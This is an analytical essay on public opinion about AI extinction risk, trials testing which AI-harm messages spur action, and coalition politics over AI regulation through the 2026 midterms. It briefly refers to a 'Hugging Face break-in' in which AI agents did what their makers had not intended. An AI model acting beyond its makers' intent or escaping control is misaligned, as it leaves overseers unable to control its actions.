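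A Politico poll found that most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity, but a majority had already agreed with something very similar in 2023. The poll therefore doesn't show that opinion had changed, although *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) presented it as a new state of alarm.

At the end of September, Quinnipiac University found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. That is 28 points above YouGov's April figure of 45%. Some of the gap arises because the polls offered different answer options. In April, 18% chose "not sure", while all but 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave a view. Leaving out the unsure raises the April figure to 54%. The remaining 19 points reflect both Quinnipiac's softer wording ("could potentially threaten" instead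 of "will cause the end") and any real change in opinion, and there is no way to separate the two.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September, provides better evidence of a rise. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Liberals made up 27% of adults in a May 2026 poll (CBS News/YouGov, 2026), so their 19-point shift would by itself add about five points to the national figure. If moderates stayed where they were, roughly half of Americans now worry about AI ending humanity.

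The liberal shift seems to have started before the summer, however. In August 2025 Republicans were still slightly more likely than Democrats to pick AI as a cause of extinction (18% against 12%). By early spring 2026, when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending humanity, Democrats were more concerned (46% against 37%). The break-in and the resignation probably strengthened the shift, but almost all the autumn polling came after both events, so it cannot show which mattered more.

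YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious in a survey from 18 to 21 September. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry about AI's impact was also growing in Britain in the week of the warnings.

Broader attitudes to AI moved much less. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Unease about the pace of AI was also common before the break-in at Hugging Face. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reported in June that most Americans held this view, including 79% of people aged 65 and over. The AP-NORC poll that Bull reports, in which 64% of Americans said AI was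 developing too fast, came out a month after Coxon's resignation but need not be a reaction to it.

People also wanted less drastic action than headlines about extinction might suggest. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% of respondents wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found more support for slowing development than for stopping it.

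Worry about catastrophe therefore rose by September, probably by several points nationally and much more among liberals. It is unclear whether the rise lasted. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reported on 26 October that fear of AI outranked fear of a loved one dying or becoming seriously ill. That suggests the alarm had not vanished, but "fear of AI" may as easily mean fear of losing a job or of surveillance as fear of extinction. The report also came less than seven weeks after the resignation, whereas the alarm of spring 2023 took up to 20 months to fade to its low point. Another round of the YouGov question in 2027 would be better evidence of whether the rise lasted than the autumn's headlines.

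### Why dread theory predicted more alarm

Until this autumn, the public was clearly less worried about superintelligence than about nuclear war, even though superintelligence has nearly all the traits of a dread risk and should therefore cause similar worry. In April 2023 at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did (YouGov), and in April 2026 fewer than one in five were very concerned.

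Part of the explanation is that the dread scales measure how bad and how controllable a hazard is, but not whether people believe it is real. People seldom dread something they expect not to happen, however bad it would be. Everyone agrees that reactors and warheads exist, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. In YouGov's April survey, 27% of Americans thought it unlikely that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, and another 19% weren't sure.

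People know AI mostly as a helpful product they chose to use. In the Yahoo News survey from October 2025, 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful, while most respondents thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. The affect heuristic would lead people to judge future systems partly by their feelings about present ones, since both are called "AI".

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers that have no link to their own experience. Avoiding reminders of death can't explain why AI differs from nuclear war, which also threatens everyone with death and which 42% of Britons named without prompting. Lack of experience is a better explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the television film *The Day After* changed American minds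 about nuclear weapons in 1983, schoolbooks covered Hiroshima and millions of people remembered bombed cities. There have been plenty of films about AI too, but no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima, and the films may have made the danger seem like fiction.

The theory has not simply failed. The rating studies never measured what people think of unprompted, and many Americans do respond with something like dread when pollsters ask about extinction from AI. Hearing the case at length can raise their estimates of the risk further. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled a Harvard audience before and after about an hour of talk and questions. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 who had heard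 little about the argument before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote.

The Hugging Face break-in provided a real example, previously missing, of AI agents doing what their makers had not intended. Like Three Mile Island, it suggested that the operators were not in control. Yet in Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were still more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents doing so. This fits Sandman's account of outrage better than Slovic's account of dread, because if dread were taking hold as it did with nuclear power, people should mainly fear the machines escaping control.

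The widening political gap is also hard to explain with dread theory, which gives each hazard a single position on its map for the whole public. Liberals and conservatives heard the same warnings in September, but on the YouGov question only liberals are more worried than in 2023. Trust may explain this better than any quality of AI, since conservatives have more reason to trust the Republican administration now dealing with the AI companies. If so, the gap should narrow or reverse when a Democrat is president, even if the technology looks just as dangerous.

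## Which harms move people from worry to action?

American voters who think AI will probably end humanity are hardly more likely than other voters to make AI a priority. Researchers have therefore begun to test which arguments about AI lead people to act on their views by signing petitions, protesting, donating or voting. In the two main tests, one British and one American, the extinction argument ranked last, but a different argument ranked first in each.

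### A British trial of 11 arguments

In early 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. It tested 11 arguments about AI's harms, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and the risk that a superintelligence drives humanity extinct, and measured how willing people were to act after reading. The lab registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results.

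On the lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores come from *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay that a technology founder posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The lab's own article on the left-wing site ZNetwork gives no scores but ranks the environment first, jobs much lower and extinction last.

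Neither account explains how the lab built the index. A score of 100 probably marks the best of the 11 arguments, with the others measured against it. The extinction argument came last but still scored 14, so zero can't mark the worst of the 11. It may represent the answers of people who read no argument. If so, the extinction argument moved people about a seventh as far as the environmental one.

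The index would then show the order of the arguments and the ratios between them, but not how large their effects were. If the environmental argument raised willingness to act by ten points on a 100-point scale, job loss would have raised it by 5.8 points and extinction by 1.4, and those differences should matter to campaigners. If the environmental argument raised it by only one point, the index would be the same, but the choice of argument would hardly matter.

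The middle of the ranking is also less certain than the ends. If each person read one argument, about 315 people read each. With groups that small, and about a quarter of people signing a petition, chance could plausibly explain a difference of less than about seven percentage points between two arguments.

Over a quarter of participants, at least 867 people, signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. Signing is better evidence than a stated intention. But the figure combines all the arguments, so it does not show that people who read about the environment signed more often than those who read about extinction.

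The lab has interests on both sides of this question. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors fund research and charitable projects, it promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately, and many of them would have preferred a different result. The proposal also lists the Climate Emergency Fund as a recent funder, and the ZNetwork article praises that fund's grants to groups fighting data centres and urges other foundations to follow. The lab registered its plan in advance, which limits how far such interests could affect the ranking, but they could still have affected which arguments it chose and how well it wrote them.

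An academic experiment by Brodeur gives the environmental result some independent support. Negative messages about AI's environmental effects raised support for regulating AI and lowered support for subsidising it, and it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. However, the experiment measured only opinions, which are easier to change than behaviour.

### An American test of 18 messages

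Trippenbach and colleagues wrote three short messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, which here mostly means extinction. They tested the messages in a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling.

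Each person therefore saw 60 messages, counting repeats, and each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its "least" picks from its "most" picks and divide by the number of appearances. A message that people picked as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 500 times would score (1,200 − 500) / 3,500, or +0.2. Every question adds one "most" pick and one "least" pick, so the scores of the 18 messages must average about zero. A theme can come last and still persuade people if the other five persuade them more.

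Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the results it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The threat of weapons of mass destruction was modestly effective, mainly among the oldest respondents and Trump voters. This doesn't fit well with the idea that Americans ignore anything catastrophic. The reason may be that weapons involve human misuse. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, Americans worried more about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone.

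Each theme had only three messages, so one low-scoring message could pull down a theme's average. Mental health did poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that left its user doubting reality. Without that message, the theme's average was zero, as people picked the other two as "most" about as often as "least".

A bigger problem is that the researchers wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but measured only which ones people found compelling. People can be poor judges of what would move them. In LSE's *how climate movements can use social media*, a researcher named Shreedhar recalls that people asked for gentle, polite climate messages. But when the team tried its messages on 350,000 people, urgent ones did better, as did images of flooding close to home.

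The team members are also campaigners. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, and the others for the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. Their paper argues for campaigning on everyday harms, then presents the test as confirming that argument. Researchers who expect extinction messages to fail may unintentionally write weaker ones, so an AI safety group that wrote its own might get a better result.

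### Why the winners differ

| | British trial | American test |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Early 2026 | October 2025 |
| People | 3,467 | 1,063 |
| Outcome | Willingness to act, plus a real petition | Most and least compelling messages |
| First | Environment | Jobs, then children |
| Last | Extinction | Existential risk |
| Notable omission | Children | Environment |

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because neither test included the message that did best in the other. The Americans saw no message about the environment, and the British trial's argument about relationships did not focus on children. In both tests, messages about job loss worked better than messages about extinction. Nobody has yet directly compared messages about the environment with messages about children.

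The date of a trial may also affect which message wins. The LessWrong essay reports that anger about child safety surged in the British participants' written comments during the week when the Grok scandal was loudest. A trial that included a child safety message that week might have had a different winner. Data centres have become more unpopular in the United States since October 2025, so an environmental message would probably do better there today than it would have then.

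Where people live could also explain some of the difference. Britons named climate change far more often than any other likely cause of human extinction, so an environmental argument connects AI to something many of them already worry about. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that inflation and living costs made the jobs messages stronger in the United States.

Of all the themes, job loss seems to be the one whose results depend most on which outcome is measured. It did best when Americans chose the most compelling message, but it reached only 58 when the British were asked about acting. The American focus groups may explain the difference. People cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw their own job as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

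Campaigners can go wrong by assuming that people will act on the harms that worry them most. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) credits Social Change Lab with finding that AI-enabled warfare causes the most concern, and infers that it is the likeliest to cause protest. The lab's trial gives a reason to doubt that inference, because job loss, the harm people mention most when unprompted, was far from the most effective at moving them to act.

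### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute extinction's weak effect on action to the same three psychological barriers that might explain why superintelligence causes so little dread. All three come from research on other subjects.

Trippenbach and colleagues base their first claim, that people avoid thoughts of death, on terror management theory. The theory holds that reminders of death cause anxiety, and that people defend themselves by clinging to the beliefs they already hold and playing down whatever reminded them. A slogan about everyone dying would then get attention but soon be dismissed. Trippenbach and colleagues cite studies of advertising and of families talking about cancer, but none on AI. The theory is also in some doubt, because Many Labs 4, a replication project across 21 laboratories, failed to reproduce one of its classic effects. And people who hear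 about extinction from AI do not seem to push the thought away. Most of the newcomers in the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares polled raised their estimates of the risk.

The second barrier is that people underestimate exponential growth. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 2 after one year and 1,024 after ten. Someone who expects it to grow by 1 every year will guess 11. Experiments have found this bias even in highly educated people, and it could easily make forecasts of rapid AI progress sound absurd. But Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure the bias in their respondents, so their test can't show that it explains the ranking.

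Both barriers would explain why people don't believe in the danger, but not why voters who think extinction is likely still don't make AI a priority.

The third barrier, the lack of any personal experience of the danger, might explain the rankings. It rests on the "self-reference effect", which psychologists first showed in memory studies, where people remembered words better after asking themselves whether the words described them. Applying the effect to politics is a stretch, but this barrier fits the rankings better than the other two.

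People may act on a harm because it is close in time and falls on someone they care about, even if it doesn't fall on them. Few people in the British trial can have lived beside an AI data centre, yet the environmental argument worked best. The trial also linked action to harms that are happening now and to concern for others, especially people the participants felt responsible for. In the American test, people aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to the messages on children and jobs, although most of them had no young child or career to protect.

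### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think that talk of extinction does harm by distracting from the damage AI is already causing. The public, the press and governments can attend to only so many problems, they argue, and extinction takes a large share of that attention because it is dramatic and often raised by famous people. Biased hiring software, surveillance and the exploitation of workers get less. AI companies may even benefit, because concern about a hypothetical catastrophe restricts them less today than rules on the products they already sell. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made a version of this distraction argument in 2023, in reply to the open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

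The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with about 10,800 Americans and Britons to test whether concern about AI catastrophe reduces concern about AI's present harms. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of present harms or a benefit to society. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe but barely changed concern about present harms. Participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

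This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, and with so many participants, a large distraction effect would probably have shown up. It also counts against the first of the three barriers, because people who read about catastrophe became more worried about it.

Experiments that show people headlines provide little evidence on whether concern about extinction distracts institutions from present harms. A person can worry about both at once, but a newspaper has one front page, a parliament has limited time for bills, and a foundation that funds one cause has less money for another. If an editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about a faulty benefits algorithm, readers never see the second story. The experiments can't detect this effect because the editor chooses before readers see any headlines.

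Evidence on whether attention to one AI harm crowds out attention to another within institutions is mostly anecdotal. In 2025, California's legislature passed a companion chatbot law in the same session as SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, so one did not crowd out the other there. The British government built its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park around frontier AI, but it's hard to know whether ministers would otherwise have spent that time on other AI harms.

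Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) suggests that campaigners don't have to choose between present harms and catastrophe. The American research firm found that one sequence of messages worked with men and women on both the left and the right. It began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in and then catastrophe, and ended with remedies such as government testing and an emergency "kill switch". Engagious describes the effect of the whole sequence, so the result doesn't show whether the catastrophe part helped.

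### Why anger may do more than fear

In the British trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Psychologists often explain the difference between anger and fear by what people believe about their situation. Angry people believe somebody has done wrong and could have acted differently, and they tend to feel they can do something about it. Frightened people see a danger as uncertain and beyond their control, and they are more likely to avoid it or look for someone to protect them.

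Residents who oppose a data centre have a company to blame and a council vote to influence. Someone frightened by superintelligence can blame the AI companies too, but so far those companies have not caused the catastrophe in question, and it isn't obvious what an ordinary person should do on Monday morning. The LessWrong essay makes a similar point when it argues that a story in which everyone dies offers nobody to rescue and leaves people feeling powerless. (It attributes this to Trippenbach and colleagues, whose third barrier is about personal experience.)

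However, the trial does not show that anger causes action. The lab randomised the arguments, but people's emotions also depended on their temperament, and those already inclined to protest may get angry more easily. The result also matched what the lab already thought. In a Waging Nonviolence (2025) article published before the trial, it had listed grievances, and the anger they cause, first among the five ingredients of a successful movement.

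A later trial by the same lab separates anger from the sense that acting works. In *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of talking about protest rights on 3,493 British adults. They used more than 30 versions of each framing, so the result could not depend on a single wording, as it had on one line about a therapist in the American test.

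Texts showing that protest had won concrete victories made people two percentage points more likely to click through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP. No other framing had a clear effect on clicks. The texts seem to have worked mainly by convincing people that protest can make a difference and that the new laws could affect them personally. These two beliefs together explained about 63% of the effect on willingness to act. Texts about companies using the courts to stop protests changed opinions of the restrictions most, mainly by making people angry.

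Anger was better at changing minds, and hope of success was better at getting people to act. Ostarek and colleagues suspect that anger is better at bringing people into a movement than at keeping them there, and they suggest combining it with hope. The study was about protest rights, not AI, but the result casts some doubt on plans to mobilise people by outrage alone. It also suggests that the extinction argument might do better alongside evidence that public pressure can change what AI companies do. That would be a hard case to make in Britain, where 73% of people think protest rarely or never makes a difference.

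Kim Witte and Mike Allen's 2000 review of research on fear in health campaigns similarly found that frightening messages changed behaviour most when they also convinced people that they could do something about the danger. Fear may therefore be less of an obstacle than the British trial implies, as long as the message also gives people a plan.

### From a petition to a vote

All of these experiments measured people shortly after they read something once. Real campaigns repeat a message for months, often through friends and neighbours, while opponents respond. The effect of a single text usually fades, and nobody has checked whether the ranking of AI's harms would stay the same after a month of argument. Social Change Lab warned in its funding proposal that messages might work in a controlled setting but fail to mobilise anyone outside it.

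The acts were also small, such as signing an online petition, which takes seconds. Ostarek and colleagues calculate that if a message reached a million people, a two-point effect would mean about 20,000 more of them taking a first step. Far fewer would probably attend a meeting or change their vote. None of the studies followed participants to an election. A better test would be to send different leaflets to randomly chosen neighbourhoods before a local election in which AI rules or a data centre were at stake, then compare the results.

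Both rankings also predate the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation, which gave people who fear catastrophe recent events to cite. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, drew around 300 people to a London protest in February 2026, its largest until then. By 21 November it was drawing around 1,000 to a rally, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026).

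The LessWrong essay, written before the second rally, contrasts the 300 with more than 1,800 signatures on one petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition takes much less effort than spending a day in London, so the comparison makes the petition look stronger than it is. Still, PauseAI's growth has not closed the gap with the campaigns against data centres. Before Seattle's moratorium, residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails.

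## Who joins the coalitions for AI regulation?

Unions, trade associations, charities and elected officials do most of the lobbying on AI, since most people who sign a petition about it never lobby a legislator. A contested bill usually needs support from several of these groups. Few voters prioritize extinction risk, so a bill about catastrophic risk depends heavily on groups that took up AI for other reasons.

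### How coalitions form and win

In the 1980s the political scientist Paul Sabatier developed the advocacy coalition framework to explain why the same people oppose each other over a policy for decades. In this account, legislators, officials, campaigners and researchers work with people who share their beliefs. Their most general values almost never change. A coalition stays together because its members agree on questions within one policy area, such as how serious a problem is and who should deal with it. They can bargain over details like the size of a fine.

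The groups that want AI regulated make an odd coalition because they disagree about which problem is most serious. They include bereaved parents, illustrators and researchers who expect AI to cause human extinction. They do agree that AI companies will not restrain themselves and that the government should make them. That may be enough for them to resist a common threat, but it gives them little help in writing a law.

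The economist Bruce Yandle gave a less flattering account of such coalitions in 1983, known as "bootleggers and Baptists". When some American states banned alcohol sales on Sundays, Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. Without needing to meet, the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law and the bootleggers gave them a financial one. In AI, the bootleggers might be record companies that would earn licence fees, or a developer that could follow a safety rule more cheaply than its rivals.

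In his 2011 book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business lobbies usually get their way on subjects that voters ignore, because they have expertise and access to policymakers. He argued that they lose much of that advantage once voters start paying attention.

### Who backed a bill about catastrophe

California's SB 1047 was an early test of whether groups with everyday grievances would support AI safety regulation. The 2024 bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test those models for the ability to cause critical harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office.

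The bill's three sponsoring groups gave different reasons for supporting it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, stressed severe harm from powerful models. Economic Security California Action wanted to curb the "unchecked power" of large technology companies.

The coalition supporting the bill was narrow at first. A June 2024 California State Assembly analysis lists 39 registered supporters, mostly AI safety organisations, start-ups and investors. Only one was a union, SEIU California, which represents service workers. The opponents included the state Chamber of Commerce, the main technology trade associations and an association of traffic barricade suppliers. The Chamber complained that the bill regulated the technology itself instead of its high-risk uses.

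By September the coalition was much broader. More than 125 actors, directors and musicians, including the leaders of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill (the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024)). SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also sent their own letters (the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*). The sponsors' list, which the forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* reproduces, also includes the food workers' union UFCW, the Iron Workers, the California Federation of Labor Unions and the campaign group ParentsTogether.

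The performers wrote to Newsom a week after he had signed bills protecting actors from unauthorised digital copies. They thanked him for those laws, then argued that SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone". Having entered AI politics over their own grievance, they went on to support a bill that did nothing for their incomes. This is probably the clearest case of an everyday grievance leading to support for safety regulation, but it involved a few well-organised professions. The bill's sponsors counted about 4,000 calls to the governor's office, whereas Seattle residents later sent 96,000 emails about data centres in their city.

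The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that SB 1047 would entrench the largest developers. That would have given OpenAI and Meta a reason to support the bill, but both opposed it, as did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported it. The bootlegger theory therefore explains little of this dispute. Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September.

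### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban was the top priority of companies such as Microsoft and Meta, and Trump's advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it (Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025)).

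The ban threatened every state AI law, so groups with different grievances opposed it. State officials objected first. More than 260 legislators from all 50 states wrote that it would remove protections against harms such as deepfake scams and algorithmic discrimination (StateScoop). Forty attorneys general called it "irresponsible". Seventeen Republican governors also opposed the ban, as did the law centre of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (The Spokesman-Review). Hundreds of organisations and elected officials signed further letters, which the office of Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released in late June (Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*).

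Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had the most influence in the Senate on the proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws. Her state has a large music industry and had passed the ELVIS Act to protect singers' voices. She also argued that the ban would undermine state laws on children's online safety and privacy. On the weekend before the vote, she reached a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main advocate in the Senate. It would have halved the ban to five years and exempted some state laws (Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*).

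The exemptions did not satisfy the other opponents. A state law on an exempt subject could still lose its protection if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and any effective child-safety rule places some burden on chatbot companies. Blackburn withdrew her support, citing problems with the wording, and joined Cantwell, Edward Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in proposing to delete the whole provision.

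On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI regulation from the budget bill. The only vote to keep it came from Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider bill. The margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, who had backed the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise failed. Cruz blamed China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups, but did not mention the Republican governors and attorneys general who had also opposed the ban (PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

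Business lost this fight although few voters were following it. Culpepper's account would predict business to win in such cases, but it mostly concerns business facing weak or scattered opponents. Here the opponents were officials defending their own powers, and many belonged to the party in control of the Senate. The members of the alliance did not have to agree on what good AI regulation would look like, since they all wanted only to stop the ban.

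### Preemption after the vote

That autumn supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out. In a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposes preemption, voters opposed adding it by 57% to 19%, and Trump voters by 43% to 25% (Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*).

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would. The draft was to exempt state laws on child safety and data centre infrastructure, which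 address two of the most common public grievances, but not state rules on frontier models.

The administration had published its recommendations for a preemption law by September 2026, according to *Rising AI Opposition*, a briefing from The Conference Board, a business research group. Congress had not passed such a law by the November election. Republican officials continued to use state law against AI companies, as in Florida's suit against OpenAI in June and the eight states' suits in October.

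People can oppose preemption and still prefer federal regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 52% of Americans thought the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI. Industry groups that want one national rulebook can fairly cite this figure, but the proposal Congress rejected in 2025 would have banned state rules and put almost no federal rules in their place.

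### The groups and their money

By late 2026 the groups pressing for regulation included the following:

| Group | Main demands | Political action |
|---|---|---|
| Safety organisations | Tests and outside audits of frontier models, or a halt to their development | Co-sponsored SB 1047, opposed preemption |
| Service, office and transport unions | Human control of workplace decisions, protection for jobs | SEIU backed SB 1047 |
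| Creative workers and companies | Consent, payment, control over voice and likeness | Lawsuits, the letter for SB 1047 |
| Parents' and child-safety groups | Age limits, liability for chatbot companies | ParentsTogether backed SB 1047, others opposed preemption |
| Environmental and local groups | Pauses on data centres, no increase in bills | Council campaigns and ballot measures |
| Left-wing populists | Taxes on AI companies or public ownership of them | Advertisements against candidates they link to the industry |
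| Right-wing populists | Protection for children and rural communities, state powers | Opposed preemption and data centres |

Opponents of regulation include most large AI companies and their investors. On data centres, they also include building-trades unions, whose members get the construction work.

Much of the money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). The network supports light regulation and a federal law that overrides state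 rules.

A rival network, Public First, started a few months later. It argues for binding rules on frontier developers, and much of its money comes from one of them, Anthropic, which gave $40 million to the network's non-profit arm, according to Gage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company specified its gifts could not be spent on elections. But a gift that pays for lobbying leaves other donors' money free for campaigns, so the restriction matters less than it seems to.

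Anthropic is a better candidate for the bootlegger than anyone in the SB 1047 fight. It already tests its models for dangerous abilities, so a law requiring such tests would cost it less than it would cost a rival that does not, and it could still present the law as a moral cause. But the rules would bind Anthropic too, and a company interested only in profit would find it simpler to back light regulation, as OpenAI's president does. Anthropic's financial interests alone don't show whether profit or moral conviction is its stronger motive.

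The two networks spent $50.7 million on party primaries. They spent over $21 million of that on one Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future tried to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

After the primaries both networks became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that their television and online advertisements also mostly avoided mentioning AI. The industry presumably did not expect to win a public argument about AI, and Sledge's sources think it had realised how unpopular it was.

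Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, instead made AI the subject of their advertisements. AI company employees and teachers' unions fund Guardrails Alliance. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, helps lead Tomorrow Together.

According to Gage, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by early November, including $44.4 million from the side that wants more regulation. Stan puts the total at $79 million. Neither total includes Musk's political spending of more than $400 million or ordinary lobbying, where large companies have the advantage.

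### More partisan, but still low on the list

Until recently, Democrats were more optimistic about AI than Republicans. The table compares results from the survey behind Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, and the University of Southern California survey that Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026) report.

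| View | Survey | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that AI will act in the public interest | Rutgers, late 2024 | 56 | 45 |
| Confident that AI will act in the public interest | Rutgers, July 2026 | 44 | 56 |
| AI needs strict regulation | Rutgers, July 2026 | 62 | 57 |
| Government does too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 77 | 53 |
| Government does too little to regulate AI | Southern California, October 2026 | 86 | 68 |

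Americans' overall confidence in AI stayed at about 46% in both Rutgers surveys, but the more confident party became the less confident one. Trump returned to office between the surveys, so trust in the administration may explain both this reversal and the gap between liberals and conservatives over extinction. Majorities of both parties still want more regulation, and the parties differ by only five points on strict regulation. Rutgers recruited respondents from online panels, not at random, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a change this large.

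Other figures also suggest that party lines on AI are weaker than on most subjects. Annenberg asked whether Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump. On AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better. That 65-point gap is very large, but it was the smallest of the eight, and the gaps on immigration and the economy were at least ten points larger.

Few Americans treat AI as a priority, although Boudreau reports that 16% named it in Navigator's September poll, up from 7% in December. When The New York Times and Siena asked voters in October which issue mattered most to their vote, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), 3% named AI as the country's most important problem, more than named education.

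Yet 56% of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. These figures are compatible because the New York Times and Siena let people name one issue in their own words, while the exit poll asked about AI directly and let voters call several issues major. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so it could count voters who were angry about their electricity bills. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more voters gave that weight to corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran.

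A small group of committed voters can still influence politicians. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, describes politics as "stitching together intense voters". Hashim and colleagues compare AI to gun control and abortion, which were never top issues for most Americans but had enough single-issue voters to affect close races. No poll yet shows whether the few voters who rank AI as their top issue would switch parties over it.

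### What happened in the November midterms

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. At least seven Republican Senate seats changed hands, according to Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. In exit polls, voters expressed anger about prices, Iran and corruption in the Trump administration. Newton (2026), in *The AI backlash needs a plan*, also sees strong discontent with the administration's closeness to large technology companies.

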